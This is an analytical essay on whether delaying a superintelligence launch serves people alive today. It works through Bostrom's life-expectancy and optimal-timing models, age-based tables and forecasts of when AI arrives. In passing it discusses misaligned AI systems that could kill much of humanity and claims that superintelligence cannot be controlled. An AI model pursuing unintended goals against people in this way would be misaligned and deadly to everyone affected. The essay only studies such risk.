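# Would a Later Singularity Be Worse for People Alive Now? Self-Interest, Delay and the Recreation of Past People

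## What is at stake for someone alive today

The technological singularity is a hypothetical transition in which machines far more capable than humans take over scientific and technical progress and change the world very quickly. The best-known statement of the idea is Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. Most accounts begin with superintelligence, an AI system much better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Fitch describes the mechanism as an "intelligence explosion", in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent machines with growing skill and speed.

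Superintelligence could help people alive today live longer by improving medicine. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expects that it could cure all diseases and restore old people to youthful health. His examples include regrowing the neurons that an Alzheimer's patient has lost and destroying every tumour cell without the side effects of chemotherapy. People would still die in accidents, but someone whose yearly risk of death stayed the same as a healthy twenty-year-old's would live, on average, for more than a thousand years. No one has yet reversed ageing in a human, and the whole case for hurrying depends on the premise that a superintelligence could.

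The same event might also kill everyone. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat that outcome as close to certain and want a worldwide ban on advanced AI. Other critics think the danger is much smaller but still too large to accept, even if the chance is only one in ten.

### Four fates

Suppose that superintelligence goes into use at one definite date, the launch. Real deployment would probably be gradual, as Bostrom concedes, though he thinks the same trade-offs would apply. A person alive today can then meet one of four fates:

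- She lives to a good launch and benefits from the medicine that follows it.
- She dies before the launch, from age, illness or accident, and stays dead.
- She lives to a bad launch, which kills her along with everyone else.
- She dies before a good launch and someone later brings her back, either from a preserved brain or by rebuilding her mind from records and inference.

Delay, meaning a launch later than the earliest possible date, shifts her chances among these. Each year of waiting kills some people who would have lived to an earlier launch. If researchers use the year well, the launch is also less likely to kill the rest. Write D for her chance of dying before the launch, p for the catastrophe risk (the probability that the launch kills everyone), and c for the chance that someone who dies before a good launch later returns in a way that counts as survival. Her chance of being alive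 after the singularity is then

(1 − p) × [(1 − D) + D × c].

Delay raises D and may lower p. The usual argument about delay implicitly assumes that c is zero, in which case a later launch is worse for her whenever the rise in D outweighs the fall in p. If c were one, D would drop out of the formula, because dying before the launch would only mean missing the time until she was recreated. The safest launch date would then be the best one for her survival, however late it came.

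For the size of D, Bostrom supplies two basic figures. The first is a toll of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, which comes to about 62 million a year. The second is an average of 40 years of remaining life. Global life expectancy at birth is roughly 73 years and the median age is a little over 30, and he rounds the difference. (The subtraction is crude, since someone who has reached thirty has already escaped the deaths of childhood and can expect to pass 73.)

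If the risk of death were the same at every age, an average of forty years of remaining life would mean that about one person in forty died each year. The actual rate is less than one in a hundred, or 62 million deaths among some eight billion people, because most deaths fall on the old. A thirty-year-old is therefore much less likely to die in the next decade than the forty-year average suggests, and a ninety-year-old is much more likely to.

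### Whose good counts

Self-interest, which philosophers also call prudential interest, is what is good for a person's own life, regardless of its effect on others. The person-affecting view is a moral position that considers everyone's interests, but on which outcomes matter only through their effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of what we do. On the impersonal view, the good lives of possible future people also count, so human extinction is bad partly because those people would never be born.

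On the person-affecting view, the interests that matter in practice are those of people already alive. Bostrom (2003) argues in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* that any action large enough to alter the future will also alter who is conceived, because different sperm will fertilise different eggs. Almost no future person would exist whether or not the action is taken, so it can make almost no one in the future better or worse off. He makes an exception for fetuses and fertilised eggs, and adds that present actions probably have little or no effect on the well-being of people who have already died. That assumption would fail if later civilisations could bring them back.

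The three standards can give different answers, as in a hypothetical world of only ten people. They can launch now, with a 20% chance of killing everyone, or wait ten years and cut that chance to 5%. One of them is ninety and will die during the wait, while the other nine are certain to survive it. In this example, the value of the ten years themselves doesn't count, and nobody returns from the dead.

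The ninety-year-old has an 80% chance of a very long life if the launch happens now and no chance if it is delayed, so launching now is in her self-interest. Waiting is better for each of the other nine, because it raises their chance from 80% to 95%. On the person-affecting view, which counts all ten people, waiting is better overall even though the ninety-year-old would die, because a delayed launch saves 8.55 people on average (95% of nine) and an immediate one saves eight.

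Now suppose two of the ten people are ninety and would die before a delayed launch. An immediate launch still saves eight people on average, but a delayed one saves only 7.6, so launching immediately is now better on the person-affecting view. The eight younger people are still better off waiting. Delay is also still better on the impersonal view, because a 95% chance of a long human future is better than an 80% chance, whatever the ages of the people now alive. So an early launch can be best for existing people taken together without being best for each of them.

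People care about more than their own interests. Bostrom gives the example of an old person with a beloved grandchild, who may want a later launch than would be best for her own prospects.

### How the question arose

Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome ageing and other limits of the human body, have long measured the harm of delay by the number of people who die in the meantime. The best-known appeal of this kind is Bostrom's short story "The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant" (2005), which *Do not miss the cutoff for immortality!* (Oliver--Klozoff, 2023) retells. A dragon demands a daily delivery of people to eat, and over the centuries humanity comes to accept this and even to find it beautiful. When a weapon finally looks possible, the world races to build it while trains keep carrying people to the dragon. One designer's father is on the last train, hours before the weapon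 strikes, and the son reflects that his father would have lived if the work had started a day earlier.

The dragon stands for death by ageing, and the moral is that every day counts. In the retelling, the weapon might fail, but it does not endanger the people waiting for it. The story therefore covers the risk of dying too early but leaves out the risk of a bad launch, which makes the choice look easier than it is.

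Oliver--Klozoff's post, which the moderators of the discussion forum LessWrong rejected, makes the selfish argument in nearly pure form. Oliver--Klozoff acknowledges that AI could cause human extinction, but argues that someone alive today should prefer an attempt at the singularity within her lifetime, even with humanity less prepared, to a delay so long that she is certain to die of old age first. This is hard to fault if she cares only about her own life and has no hope of being recreated after death. But it compares an early launch only with one she cannot live to see, which is not the choice facing a thirty-year-old who is deciding whether to accept five more years of safety work.

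Other transhumanists have remarked on the fear behind the argument. In Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development*, the transhumanist who wrote *Tales of the Turing Church* recalls writing that many AI accelerationists, who want development to go as fast as possible, "feel doomed to the irreversible non-existence of certain death" unless superintelligence arrives in their lifetime.

Bostrom had accounted for the missing danger two years before he published the fable. *Astronomical Waste* argues that someone who wants to maximise total well-being, including that of future people, should always put safety ahead of speed. A civilisation spread through the local supercluster of galaxies could support so many people that each second of delay would forfeit more than ten trillion potential lives, even on his most conservative estimate. But galaxies last for billions of years, and any delay that people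 could realistically cause would last years or decades, so the loss from delay is tiny next to the loss from never spreading at all. He calculates that cutting the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

Bostrom's answer for the person-affecting view is less tidy and depends on whether anyone now alive could live to see the benefits. If nobody could, extinction would cut about 40 years from each existing life. That would be a great disaster, but he places it in the same range as world poverty and disease. However, he thought it unwarranted to put the chance of a singularity or a breakthrough against ageing "in our natural lifetime" below about 1%. Once existing people have some chance of an immensely long life, they could lose that chance in a catastrophe or by dying of old age first. A person-affecting utilitarian must balance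 the two dangers, and Bostrom concluded that she should give speed more weight than a total utilitarian would.

Bostrom held the same view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that Mindplex quotes, he wrote that a good outcome would almost certainly bring the means to "indefinitely prolong the lives of the then still-existing humans". According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book's fourteenth chapter, he thought faster progress in computer hardware would bring machine intelligence sooner. He judged that bad on balance on the impersonal view, but favoured speed on the person-affecting view because people alive now are likely to die within the century and advanced technology might save them.

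According to the notes, however, once society has even a modest chance of greatly extending life by some specific route, people who hold the person-affecting view should fear catastrophe again, because they now have far more to lose. The same applies to self-interest. Someone who can expect only an ordinary old age risks little by gambling on an earlier launch, whereas someone who will probably live to see a good launch anyway risks centuries of life to reach it slightly sooner.

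Bostrom returned to the subject in 2026 with *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, this time taking the person-affecting view and leaving the impersonal one for later work. He compares developing superintelligence to dangerous heart surgery rather than to Russian roulette, in which a player who declines to play is safe. The heart patient will probably die within months if she refuses the operation. If she accepts, she may die on the table or gain many healthy years. A short wait may be worthwhile if a more skilful surgeon might soon be available. In Bostrom's quantitative models of this choice, a short delay or none is usually best. How well the comparison fits a particular person depends on how soon she is likely to die. A healthy twenty-year-old is mortal too, but she has decades in which to wait for safer AI.

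### What "soon" and "late" mean

How long anyone would have to wait is disputed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey, conducted in April and May, on when an AI system would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median forecasts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records at prediction, gave a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians to account for the 20% chance of no such agreement this century gives, very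 roughly, a 40% chance by 2050 and a 60% chance by 2065.

These dates may be too late. The same panel expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks about three and a half hours long with 80% reliability, on a benchmark run by the research organisation METR. A model reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less.

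People closer to AI development expect more from it, and sooner. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) surveyed US adults and the staff of Anthropic, a leading AI company, and found that 91% of the staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in November that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.

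Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, estimates the chance of an automated researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, doubts the next step, from automated researcher to superintelligence. He points out that evidence of AI speeding up AI research does not show that the resulting systems will excel at everything else, since progress in other fields may have to wait for data from outside AI research.

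That doubt matters a good deal to anyone hoping for a cure. Mowshowitz separates the time until a system has some capability from the time until it has an effect in the physical world, and a sick person needs the effect. None of these forecasts gives a date for the end of ageing, which could come long after the systems arrive.

The forecasts run from next year to the later decades of this century, and the difference is a matter of life and death for many people now living. Someone who is thirty today will be fifty-four in 2050, and someone who is seventy-five will be ninety-nine. If a launch were possible in 2028 and the world chose to wait until 2033, about 310 million people would die in between at the present rate. That is a terrible number, but it is about 4% of those now alive, and nearly all the rest would reach the later date.

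Issawiki's *Late singularity*, a page of notes by Issa Rice, uses "late" to mean 200 or more years from now, as opposed to 20 or 100. The longest human life on record is 122 years, so with ordinary lifespans nobody alive today would see a singularity that late. Even if the delay made it safer, they would have a selfish reason to prefer it only if they could benefit through an earlier cure for ageing, brain preservation or recreation by people not yet born.

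## How life expectancy changes with the date of launch

Bostrom compares launch dates by how many more years a person alive today could expect to live under each. His simplest model has only two options, an immediate launch or none. His next model allows the launch to be delayed. During the delay, safety research can lower the risk of catastrophe, but people continue to die of other causes.

### Now or never

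The model compares the average 40 years of remaining life with the years people could expect if medicine after a good launch kept their yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy twenty-year-old. In developed countries that risk is between 0.05% and 0.08%, mostly from accidents and other external causes.

When the risk of death is the same every year, life expectancy is one divided by the risk. Someone with a one-in-a-hundred chance of dying each year lives for another hundred years on average. Bostrom takes a yearly risk of 0.07%, which gives 1 ÷ 0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. The two ends of the range would give 2,000 and 1,250 years. Individual lives would vary widely around the average, with about 7% of people dying within the first century and half within 970 years.

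Bostrom calls the figure conservative because a superintelligence could also prevent many accidents, infections and suicides. It is generous in other respects, because the new death rate starts on the day of the launch, with no years of clinical trials or factory-building first, and everyone gets the treatment.

An immediate launch with catastrophe risk p raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

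which holds whenever p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The model can also allow for a change in the quality of life. Write m0 for the yearly death rate before the launch and m1 for the rate after a good one, and let q0 and q1 be the value of a year of life before and after. The condition becomes

p < 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0).

If a year after the launch is worth twice as much as a year now, the ceiling on p rises from 97.1% to 98.6%, and if it is worth ten times as much, to 99.7%. These changes are small because the extra length of life has already pushed the ceiling close to 100%. Quality has a larger effect if superintelligence improves ordinary medicine but people still age. If they then had 60 years left instead of 40, the ceiling would be 33% with no change in quality and 67% if life became twice as good.

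One reader of Bostrom's paper doubted that everyone would get the treatment, and imagined a world in which only the 3,000 or so billionaires did. Uncertain access lowers an individual's ceiling on catastrophe risk, but by less than one might expect. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of living 1,400 more years and a nine-in-ten chance of living 40 more would have a life expectancy of 176 years after a good launch, so her ceiling is 77%. But for someone who is sure to be left out, any catastrophe risk shortens life expectancy.

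### Higher life expectancy and acceptable risk

If the launch has a 97% chance of killing her immediately and a 3% chance of giving her 1,400 years, her life expectancy is 42 years, compared with 40 if she refuses. Launching therefore gives her a higher life expectancy, but most people are risk-averse about their own survival and would surely refuse.

In *Full speed ahead!*, a hostile reply to the paper, Haggstrom suspects that most people would refuse much better odds too. He argues that the average person would balk at even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to a thousand. This is a guess with no survey behind it, but few people seem likely to accept a risk anywhere near 97%.

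Bostrom accepts the distinction. He told a critic that calling such a risk "acceptable" based on this model could be "highly misleading", because the model ignores how people value additional years and how the gains and losses are distributed among them. He built it to answer opponents of AI who claimed or implied that life expectancy would fall. But he is partly to blame for the misreading, because he headed the table of these ceilings "Acceptable AI-risk".

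In a footnote, Bostrom also allows the probability p to stand for the expected share of humanity that the launch kills. A 50% chance that everyone dies gives each person a 50% chance of death, and so does the certain death of a randomly chosen half of humanity, so both have the same effect on a person's life expectancy. The two cases are very different for the world, because the surviving half could have children and rebuild. One reader used that difference to attack the 97% figure on moral grounds.

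With this second meaning, the chance of losing control of a superintelligence can be much higher than p. Bostrom thinks it far from certain that a misaligned system, one with goals its makers did not intend, would kill everyone. If such a system killed half the population on average, a 40% chance of building one would add only 20 percentage points to p. He suggests that the highest tolerable chance of misalignment might therefore be as much as 100%. That seems too quick, because the formula counts 1,400 more years for everyone who survives the launch, and people living under a superintelligence that was indifferent to them might get no new medicine.

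### Surgery and Russian roulette

The now-or-never model helps explain why Bostrom prefers to compare building superintelligence to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette. He was answering, among others, the lawyer Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023), they argued that nobody can control a superintelligence because nobody can reliably explain or predict its decisions. They thought building even a safer version would be like playing Russian roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber".

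Russian roulette with five rounds in a six-chamber revolver kills about 83% of players. In the now-or-never model, launching raises life expectancy if the risk of death is below 97%, so even this gamble would raise it. The two sides could therefore agree about the odds and still disagree about the launch, because they differ over whether refusing to play is safe and whether the survivors gain anything from playing. Hunt and Yampolskiy write that there is "no hurry to develop superintelligence", which would be good advice if waiting were safe, but not for people who are already dying.

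The surgery comparison has two weaknesses. Bostrom's patient has several months to live, whereas the average person has 40 years. If "several months" means six, the patient's death rate is eighty times the average person's, so she is far more likely to die during each month of delay. She also risks only her own life, whereas a failed launch would kill everyone else too, including her children, as one reader of the paper objected.

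The comparison with surgery also raises the question of consent, because a patient agrees to her operation. Haggstrom complains that Bostrom never discusses this, and he would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launched a superintelligence. When another reader objected that the analysis left out the patient's own preferences, Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want somebody to work out the trade-offs for her. That is a good reason to do the calculations, but it supports the comparison with surgery less well, because a launch would affect eight billion people at once and most of them could not refuse it.

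### Choosing a date

The heart patient can also wait for a better surgeon. To model that choice, Bostrom lets the launch happen at any time and assumes that safety work steadily reduces the catastrophe risk until then. The model needs five quantities:

- t is the number of years until the launch.
- m0 is the death rate before the launch. An average of 40 remaining years makes it 1/40, or 0.025 a year.
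- m1 is the death rate after a good launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007 a year.
- p0 is the catastrophe risk if the launch happened today.
- r is the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk.

Safety progress cuts the risk by a fixed proportion each year. At 10% a year, a risk of 20% falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The model runs in continuous time, where a yearly fall of 10% corresponds to a rate of r = −ln(1 − 0.10), or about 0.105. The risk at time t is then p0·e^(−r·t). Similarly, the chance that she is still alive at time t is e^(−m0·t).

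Her expected remaining years, if the launch happens at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t))/m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−r·t))/m1.

The first term is the time she can expect to live before the launch. It is zero for an immediate launch and rises towards 40 years the later the launch happens. The second term is the chance that she lives to see the launch, times the chance that it goes well, times the 1,400 years (1/m1) she can expect to live after a good one.

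The best date is the one at which a little more waiting would do as much harm as good. Let p be the catastrophe risk at that moment. Per year of additional waiting, she gains and loses as follows:

- She gains the year itself, which she lives under present conditions.
- Safety work removes r × p of catastrophe risk, and each unit of risk removed is worth 1/m1 years to her.
- She runs a risk m0 of dying before the launch, and so of losing what it would have been worth to her, (1 − p)/m1 years.

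Setting the gains equal to the loss and multiplying through by m1 gives

m1 + r × p = m0 × (1 − p),

and solving for p gives the risk at which she should stop waiting:

p* = (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r).

Today's risk is p0 and it shrinks at the rate r, so it reaches p* after

t* = (1/r) × ln(p0/p*) = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0 + r)/(m0 − m1)] years.

If today's risk is already below p*, the formula gives a negative number and the best date is now. Resuming the wait later never makes sense, because as the risk falls, safety work has less of it left to remove, and people who die before the launch lose more, since the launch is more likely to succeed.

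*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) examined this trade-off before Bostrom's paper, weighing the one-off danger of a launch against other dangers that build up while humanity waits. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom's m0 shows why, because an individual faces ageing as well as the slowly building dangers to humanity as a whole.

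### A 20% risk with 10% safety progress

Take a launch that would carry a 20% risk today, with safety work removing a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The stopping point is

p* = (0.0250 − 0.0007)/(0.0250 + 0.1054) = 0.186,

or 18.6%. Today's risk is slightly higher than that, so a short wait is worthwhile. It lasts ln(0.200/0.186)/0.1054, which comes to 0.67 years, or about eight months.

The wait is so short because the net gain from waiting is small even on the first day. At a risk of 20%, safety work adds 0.105 × 0.20 × 1,400, or about 29.5, expected years of life per year of waiting, and the year itself adds one more. The chance of dying before the launch subtracts 0.025 × 0.80 × 1,400, or 28 years. The net gain therefore starts at 2.5 years per year of waiting and falls to zero after eight months.

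| Length of wait | Chance of living to the launch | Catastrophe risk at launch | Chance of surviving both | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.0% | 80.0% | 1,120.0 |
| 8 months | 98.3% | 18.6% | 80.0% | 1,120.8 |
| 5 years | 88.2% | 11.8% | 77.8% | 1,094.3 |
| 10 years | 77.9% | 7.0% | 72.4% | 1,023.1 |
| 20 years | 60.7% | 2.4% | 59.2% | 844.2 |

Launching at the best date, eight months from now, adds less than one year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, and most of that gain is the eight months she lives through while waiting. Waiting five years lowers her life expectancy by about 26 years compared with the best date, a little over 2%. The eight-month answer is therefore much less solid than it sounds. Anyone with another reason to want a safer launch could wait for years and lose only a modest share of her own life expectancy. A reader who reprogrammed Bostrom's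 model found that people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations would wait 11 years in this case.

The model probably overestimates even that modest loss, because it uses the same death rate for all ages. For most people now alive, the chance of dying during a five-year wait is well below the 12% in the table.

### When an immediate launch is best

An immediate launch gives the highest life expectancy only if today's risk is no greater than p*, which is (m0 − m1)/(m0 + r). This ceiling falls as safety progress gets faster. It is about 69% if progress is 1% a year, 19% if it is 10%, and 3% if it is 50%. The 97% ceiling from the now-or-never model applies only to someone who expects no safety progress from waiting, in which case r is zero and p* is 1 − m1/m0.

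The rule also shows how much the surgery comparison depends on the patient having little time left. For someone with six months to live, m0 is 2, compared with 0.025 for the average person. With 10% safety progress, she should go ahead at any risk up to 95%, while the average person should wait if the risk is above 19%.

The best waits for the average person are as follows.

| Safety progress per year | Highest risk at which immediate launch is best | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk | Best wait at 95% risk |
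|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97% | None | None | None |
| 0.1% | 93% | None | None | 16.9 years |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 31.4 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 9.5 months | 11.9 months | 1.1 years |

For a 95% risk and 1% safety progress, Bostrom's own table has 14.3 years where this one has 31.4. The reader who reprogrammed the model caught the error, and the formula confirms the correction. 14.3 years is the correct wait for an 80% risk at the same rate of progress, so the number seems to have been entered in the neighbouring column by mistake. Nothing else in his argument depends on it, but it made one of his longest waits less than half as long as it should be.

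Down each column, as safety progress gets faster, the best wait first lengthens and then shrinks. When progress is very slow, a year of safety work removes less risk than the year adds through ordinary deaths, so waiting makes sense only if a launch is almost certain to end in catastrophe. Faster progress makes each year of waiting more valuable, so it becomes worth waiting for a much safer launch. When progress is faster still, the wait shortens because the risk becomes low sooner. If the risk falls by 50% a year, a 20% risk drops to 10% after one year, to 5% after two, and below 3% during the third, after which more waiting brings little benefit.

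Long waits are therefore best only when safety progress is moderate, and very long waits only when the starting risk is also high. With a 20% starting risk, the best wait peaks at about 3.3 years, when safety work removes about a quarter of the risk each year. With a 50% starting risk, it peaks at about 9.6 years, when safety work removes 7 or 8% of the risk each year. Real safety work is unlikely to proceed at a steady pace, and someone who discounts distant years or dislikes risk would often want to wait longer than the table shows.

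Launching on the best date can still be very dangerous. The risk at which people should launch, p*, does not depend on the starting risk, p0. If the risk falls by 10% a year, people who start at 95% should wait 15.5 years and launch at 18.6%, the same risk that people who start at 20% accept after eight months. When progress is slower, the risk at the best date is higher. One of Bostrom's readers worked out an example in which the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. The best date comes when the risk is still 32%, with a life expectancy of 774 years. A few more decades of work would remove most of that risk, but too many of the people now alive would be dead by then.

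### Does the 1,400-year figure drive the result?

One critic objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary, and that a million or a billion would have given "launch immediately" in all but extreme cases. Bostrom admitted that he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate a point. The critic is right about the now-or-never model, where a million years would raise the ceiling from 97% to 99.996%.

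In the timing model, by contrast, the best wait is nearly the same whether a good launch brings 1,400 years of life or unlimited life. With a 50% risk and 10% safety progress, it is 9.4 years in the first case and 9.1 years in the second. (Expected years are infinite in the unlimited case, so the aim becomes to maximise the chance of living to a good launch.) The two answers are close because the length of life after the launch enters the formula only through m0 − m1, which is 0.0243 with 1,400 years and 0.0250 with unlimited life.

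A longer future makes dying before the launch and dying in the launch worse by the same proportion. Once the future is long enough, only the balance between these two dangers matters, and lengthening the future further hardly changes that balance.

The best wait is longer if a good launch extends life much less. Suppose it leaves people with an average of 60 years instead of 40, because ageing turns out to be much harder to treat than Bostrom hopes. With a 20% risk and 10% safety progress, the best wait grows from eight months to almost 11 years. If a good launch brings 200 years, the best wait is two and a half years. The result therefore depends heavily on the premise that superintelligence will defeat ageing, though the exact life expectancy matters little as long as it is many centuries.

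### Would the wait ever end?

Another objection is that the formula would postpone the launch forever. Suppose it gives a best wait of three years. A year later, births have replaced the people who died, so the average living person again has 40 years left. It might seem that the formula must then give three years again, and so on every year.

The objection leaves out that a launch a year later is safer, even though average life expectancy may be the same. After s years of waiting, the risk is p0·e^(−r·s). Substituting this for p0 in the formula gives a remaining wait of t* − s, so the recommended wait shrinks by exactly the time that has passed. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. After one year the risk is 45% and the remaining wait is 8.4 years. After five years the risk is just under 30% and the remaining wait is 4.4 years. The wait ends when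 the risk reaches 18.6%.

This answer assumes that safety work reduces the risk as fast as people expected. If nine years of research left the risk at 50%, and everyone still expected it to fall by 10% a year, the formula would give a further wait of 9.4 years. But nine years without progress would be strong evidence that safety work is slower than people thought. If someone lowered her estimate of future progress to 1% a year, the ceiling for an immediate launch would rise to 69%, above the 50% risk, so on this arithmetic she should stop waiting.

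Bostrom thinks that people might postpone a launch indefinitely, though for reasons outside the formula. People often give far more weight to an unpleasant moment when it is about to arrive. His example is a swimmer who has decided to go in but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. Ordinary discounting of the future would explain her hesitation only at a rate of about 50% a minute. People who had agreed on a launch date might also hesitate when the day came, postpone the launch, and then do the same on the next date.

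Postponement could also continue without anyone being inconsistent. If the people in charge are always healthy and not very old, it may be in their own interest to wait for decades. By then, a new group of healthy people may be in charge, with its own reasons to wait. Bostrom expects competition between developers to prevent this in most circumstances. He worries about it more if one developer is far ahead of the rest, or if an international body has wide discretion over the launch date.

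## Why the best date differs from person to person

Healthy people who kept postponing a launch could be acting in their own interest, because few of them would die during the wait. This doesn't show up in the timing model, where everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch. The actual world average is about 0.76%, based on 62 million deaths a year.

### How age changes the answer

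Whether a person should wait a little longer depends on her chance of dying during that short time, not on her average risk over the decades ahead. The stopping rule from the timing model therefore works at any age if her own current death rate, m, replaces the average. A short wait raises her life expectancy if today's catastrophe risk is above

(m − m1)/(m + r),

where m1 is the death rate after a good launch (1/1,400) and r is about 0.105 if safety work removes 10% of the risk each year.

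This threshold is 19% when m is 2.5% but only 6% when m is 0.76%, so for the world's population as a whole, waiting is worthwhile at much lower risks than the timing model implies. If the risk starts at 20% and the death rate stays at 0.76%, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. That is somewhat too long, because the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

The US Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table* gives the chance of dying within a year at each age, based on 2023 death rates. The calculation below averages the figures for men and women and assumes 10% safety progress and 1,400 years of life after a good launch. It is an illustration, not a forecast for any individual.

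| Age now | Chance of dying within a year | Risk above which waiting helps | Best wait at 20% risk | Best wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.15% | 0.7% | 19 years | 24 years |
| 50 | 0.4% | 3% | 10 years | 15 years |
| 65 | 1.3% | 11% | 4 years | 9 years |
| 80 | 4.8% | 31% | None | 3 years |
| 90 | 14% | 58% | None | None |

A person's death rate rises as she waits, and so does the catastrophe risk she should accept. She should stop waiting when the actual risk, which is falling, reaches that threshold. For a thirty-year-old who starts waiting when the risk is 20%, this happens at about age forty-nine, when the risk is just under 3%.

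A young woman has little reason to hurry, because a good launch would only lower her chance of dying this year from 0.15% to 0.07%. It would also save her from old age, but that won't become urgent for decades.

The timing model uses a 2.5% annual death rate, which is that of an American aged about seventy-three. One reader complained that Bostrom had written from the standpoint of a "60+ year old with cancer and no family". That description roughly fits the death rate, but the illness would matter more than the age. A typical sixty-year-old American gains from waiting at any risk above 7%, while someone of any age with a 20% chance of dying this year should go ahead at any risk up to 65%.

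Even people in late middle age may gain more from waiting than they suppose. *Possible Divergence in AGI Risk Tolerance between Selfish and Altruistic agents* describes a fifty-five-year-old choosing between a launch today at 50% risk and a launch in 70 years at 1% risk, and suggests that launching today may make selfish sense. That is true if those are the only options. But if the risk falls from 50% to 1% over the 70 years at a constant rate of about 5.4% a year, then at US death rates her best date is 14 years away, when the risk is 23%. She has an 86% chance of living that long, so her chance of surviving the launch is 66%.

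In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk*, a pseudonymous author estimates a 35% chance of dying because of AI and a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved, which leaves at most 22% for dying of anything else. For someone with those odds, AI is a greater threat than all other causes of death combined. The best length of delay still depends on how fast waiting would reduce the risk from AI and increase the risk of dying from other causes.

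Life tables of this kind probably put the best date for young people too early. The ONS, Britain's national statistics office, cautions that its tables assume today's death rates at each age will persist, and that tables which allow for improvement suit younger people better. If death rates fall, the best date for the thirty-year-old is even later.

For the old, the more important assumption is that everyone gets the new death rate on the day of the launch. If treatments took ten years to reach patients, about 58% of American eighty-year-olds would die before benefiting, even if the launch were immediate. This gives an eighty-year-old more reason to hurry, because a year's delay would move her treatment from age ninety to ninety-one, and about 14% of ninety-year-olds die within the year. Her threshold rises from 31% to about 57%.

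### What the extra years are worth

The best date also depends on how a person values the years she might gain. Bostrom adds a discount rate for pure time preference, which means caring less about a year of life simply because it comes later. At a rate of 3%, a year of life that starts a year from now is worth about 3% less than one that starts today. He counts the chance of dying in the meantime separately.

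Discounting future years greatly reduces what a person gains from a good launch. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 33 years at present value, while the ordinary 40 years is worth 18. A good launch then multiplies the value of the average person's remaining life by 1.8 instead of 35. Because she has less to gain, she should accept less risk and wait longer.

As in the now-or-never model, each year after a good launch can also count for more than a year before it.

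Finally, people may value the thousandth extra year less than the tenth. Bostrom represents this with a standard formula for the value of a life containing x discounted, quality-weighted years:

u(x) = x^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ).

If γ is zero, every year counts equally. The higher γ is, the faster the value of additional years declines, and the less willing a person is to gamble the years she already has. He uses values of 0.15, 0.26 and 0.35, based on estimates from health economics. At 0.26, doubling the number of years makes a life 1.67 times as valuable.

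The table shows what each assumption does to the best wait in three cases. All of them keep the 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | 20% risk, 10% safety progress | 50% risk, 10% safety progress | 50% risk, 1% safety progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting, same quality of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | None |
| Discounting at 1.5% | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | 3.0 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
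| Discounting at 5% | 3.8 years | 12.5 years | 55.7 years |
| Life twice as good, discounting at 1.5% | None | 7.7 years | None |
| Life twice as good, discounting at 3% | None | 6.7 years | None |
| Life twice as good, discounting at 5% | None | 5.7 years | None |
| Life ten times as good, discounting at 3% | None | 4.1 years | None |
| Life twice as good, discounting at 3%, γ = 0.15 | 2 months | 7.7 years | 1 year |
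| Life twice as good, discounting at 3%, γ = 0.26 | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |
| Life twice as good, discounting at 3%, γ = 0.35 | 1.9 years | 9.0 years | 7.1 years |

The best wait depends fairly little on a person's values when safety work removes 10% of the risk each year. When it removes only 1% a year and the risk starts at 50%, the best wait ranges from zero to more than 50 years, depending on values about which reasonable people differ. With a 3% annual discount rate and no improvement in quality of life, the best wait is 29 years, and at the model's death rate more than half of the people now alive would die before it ended.

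### When impatience favours an earlier launch

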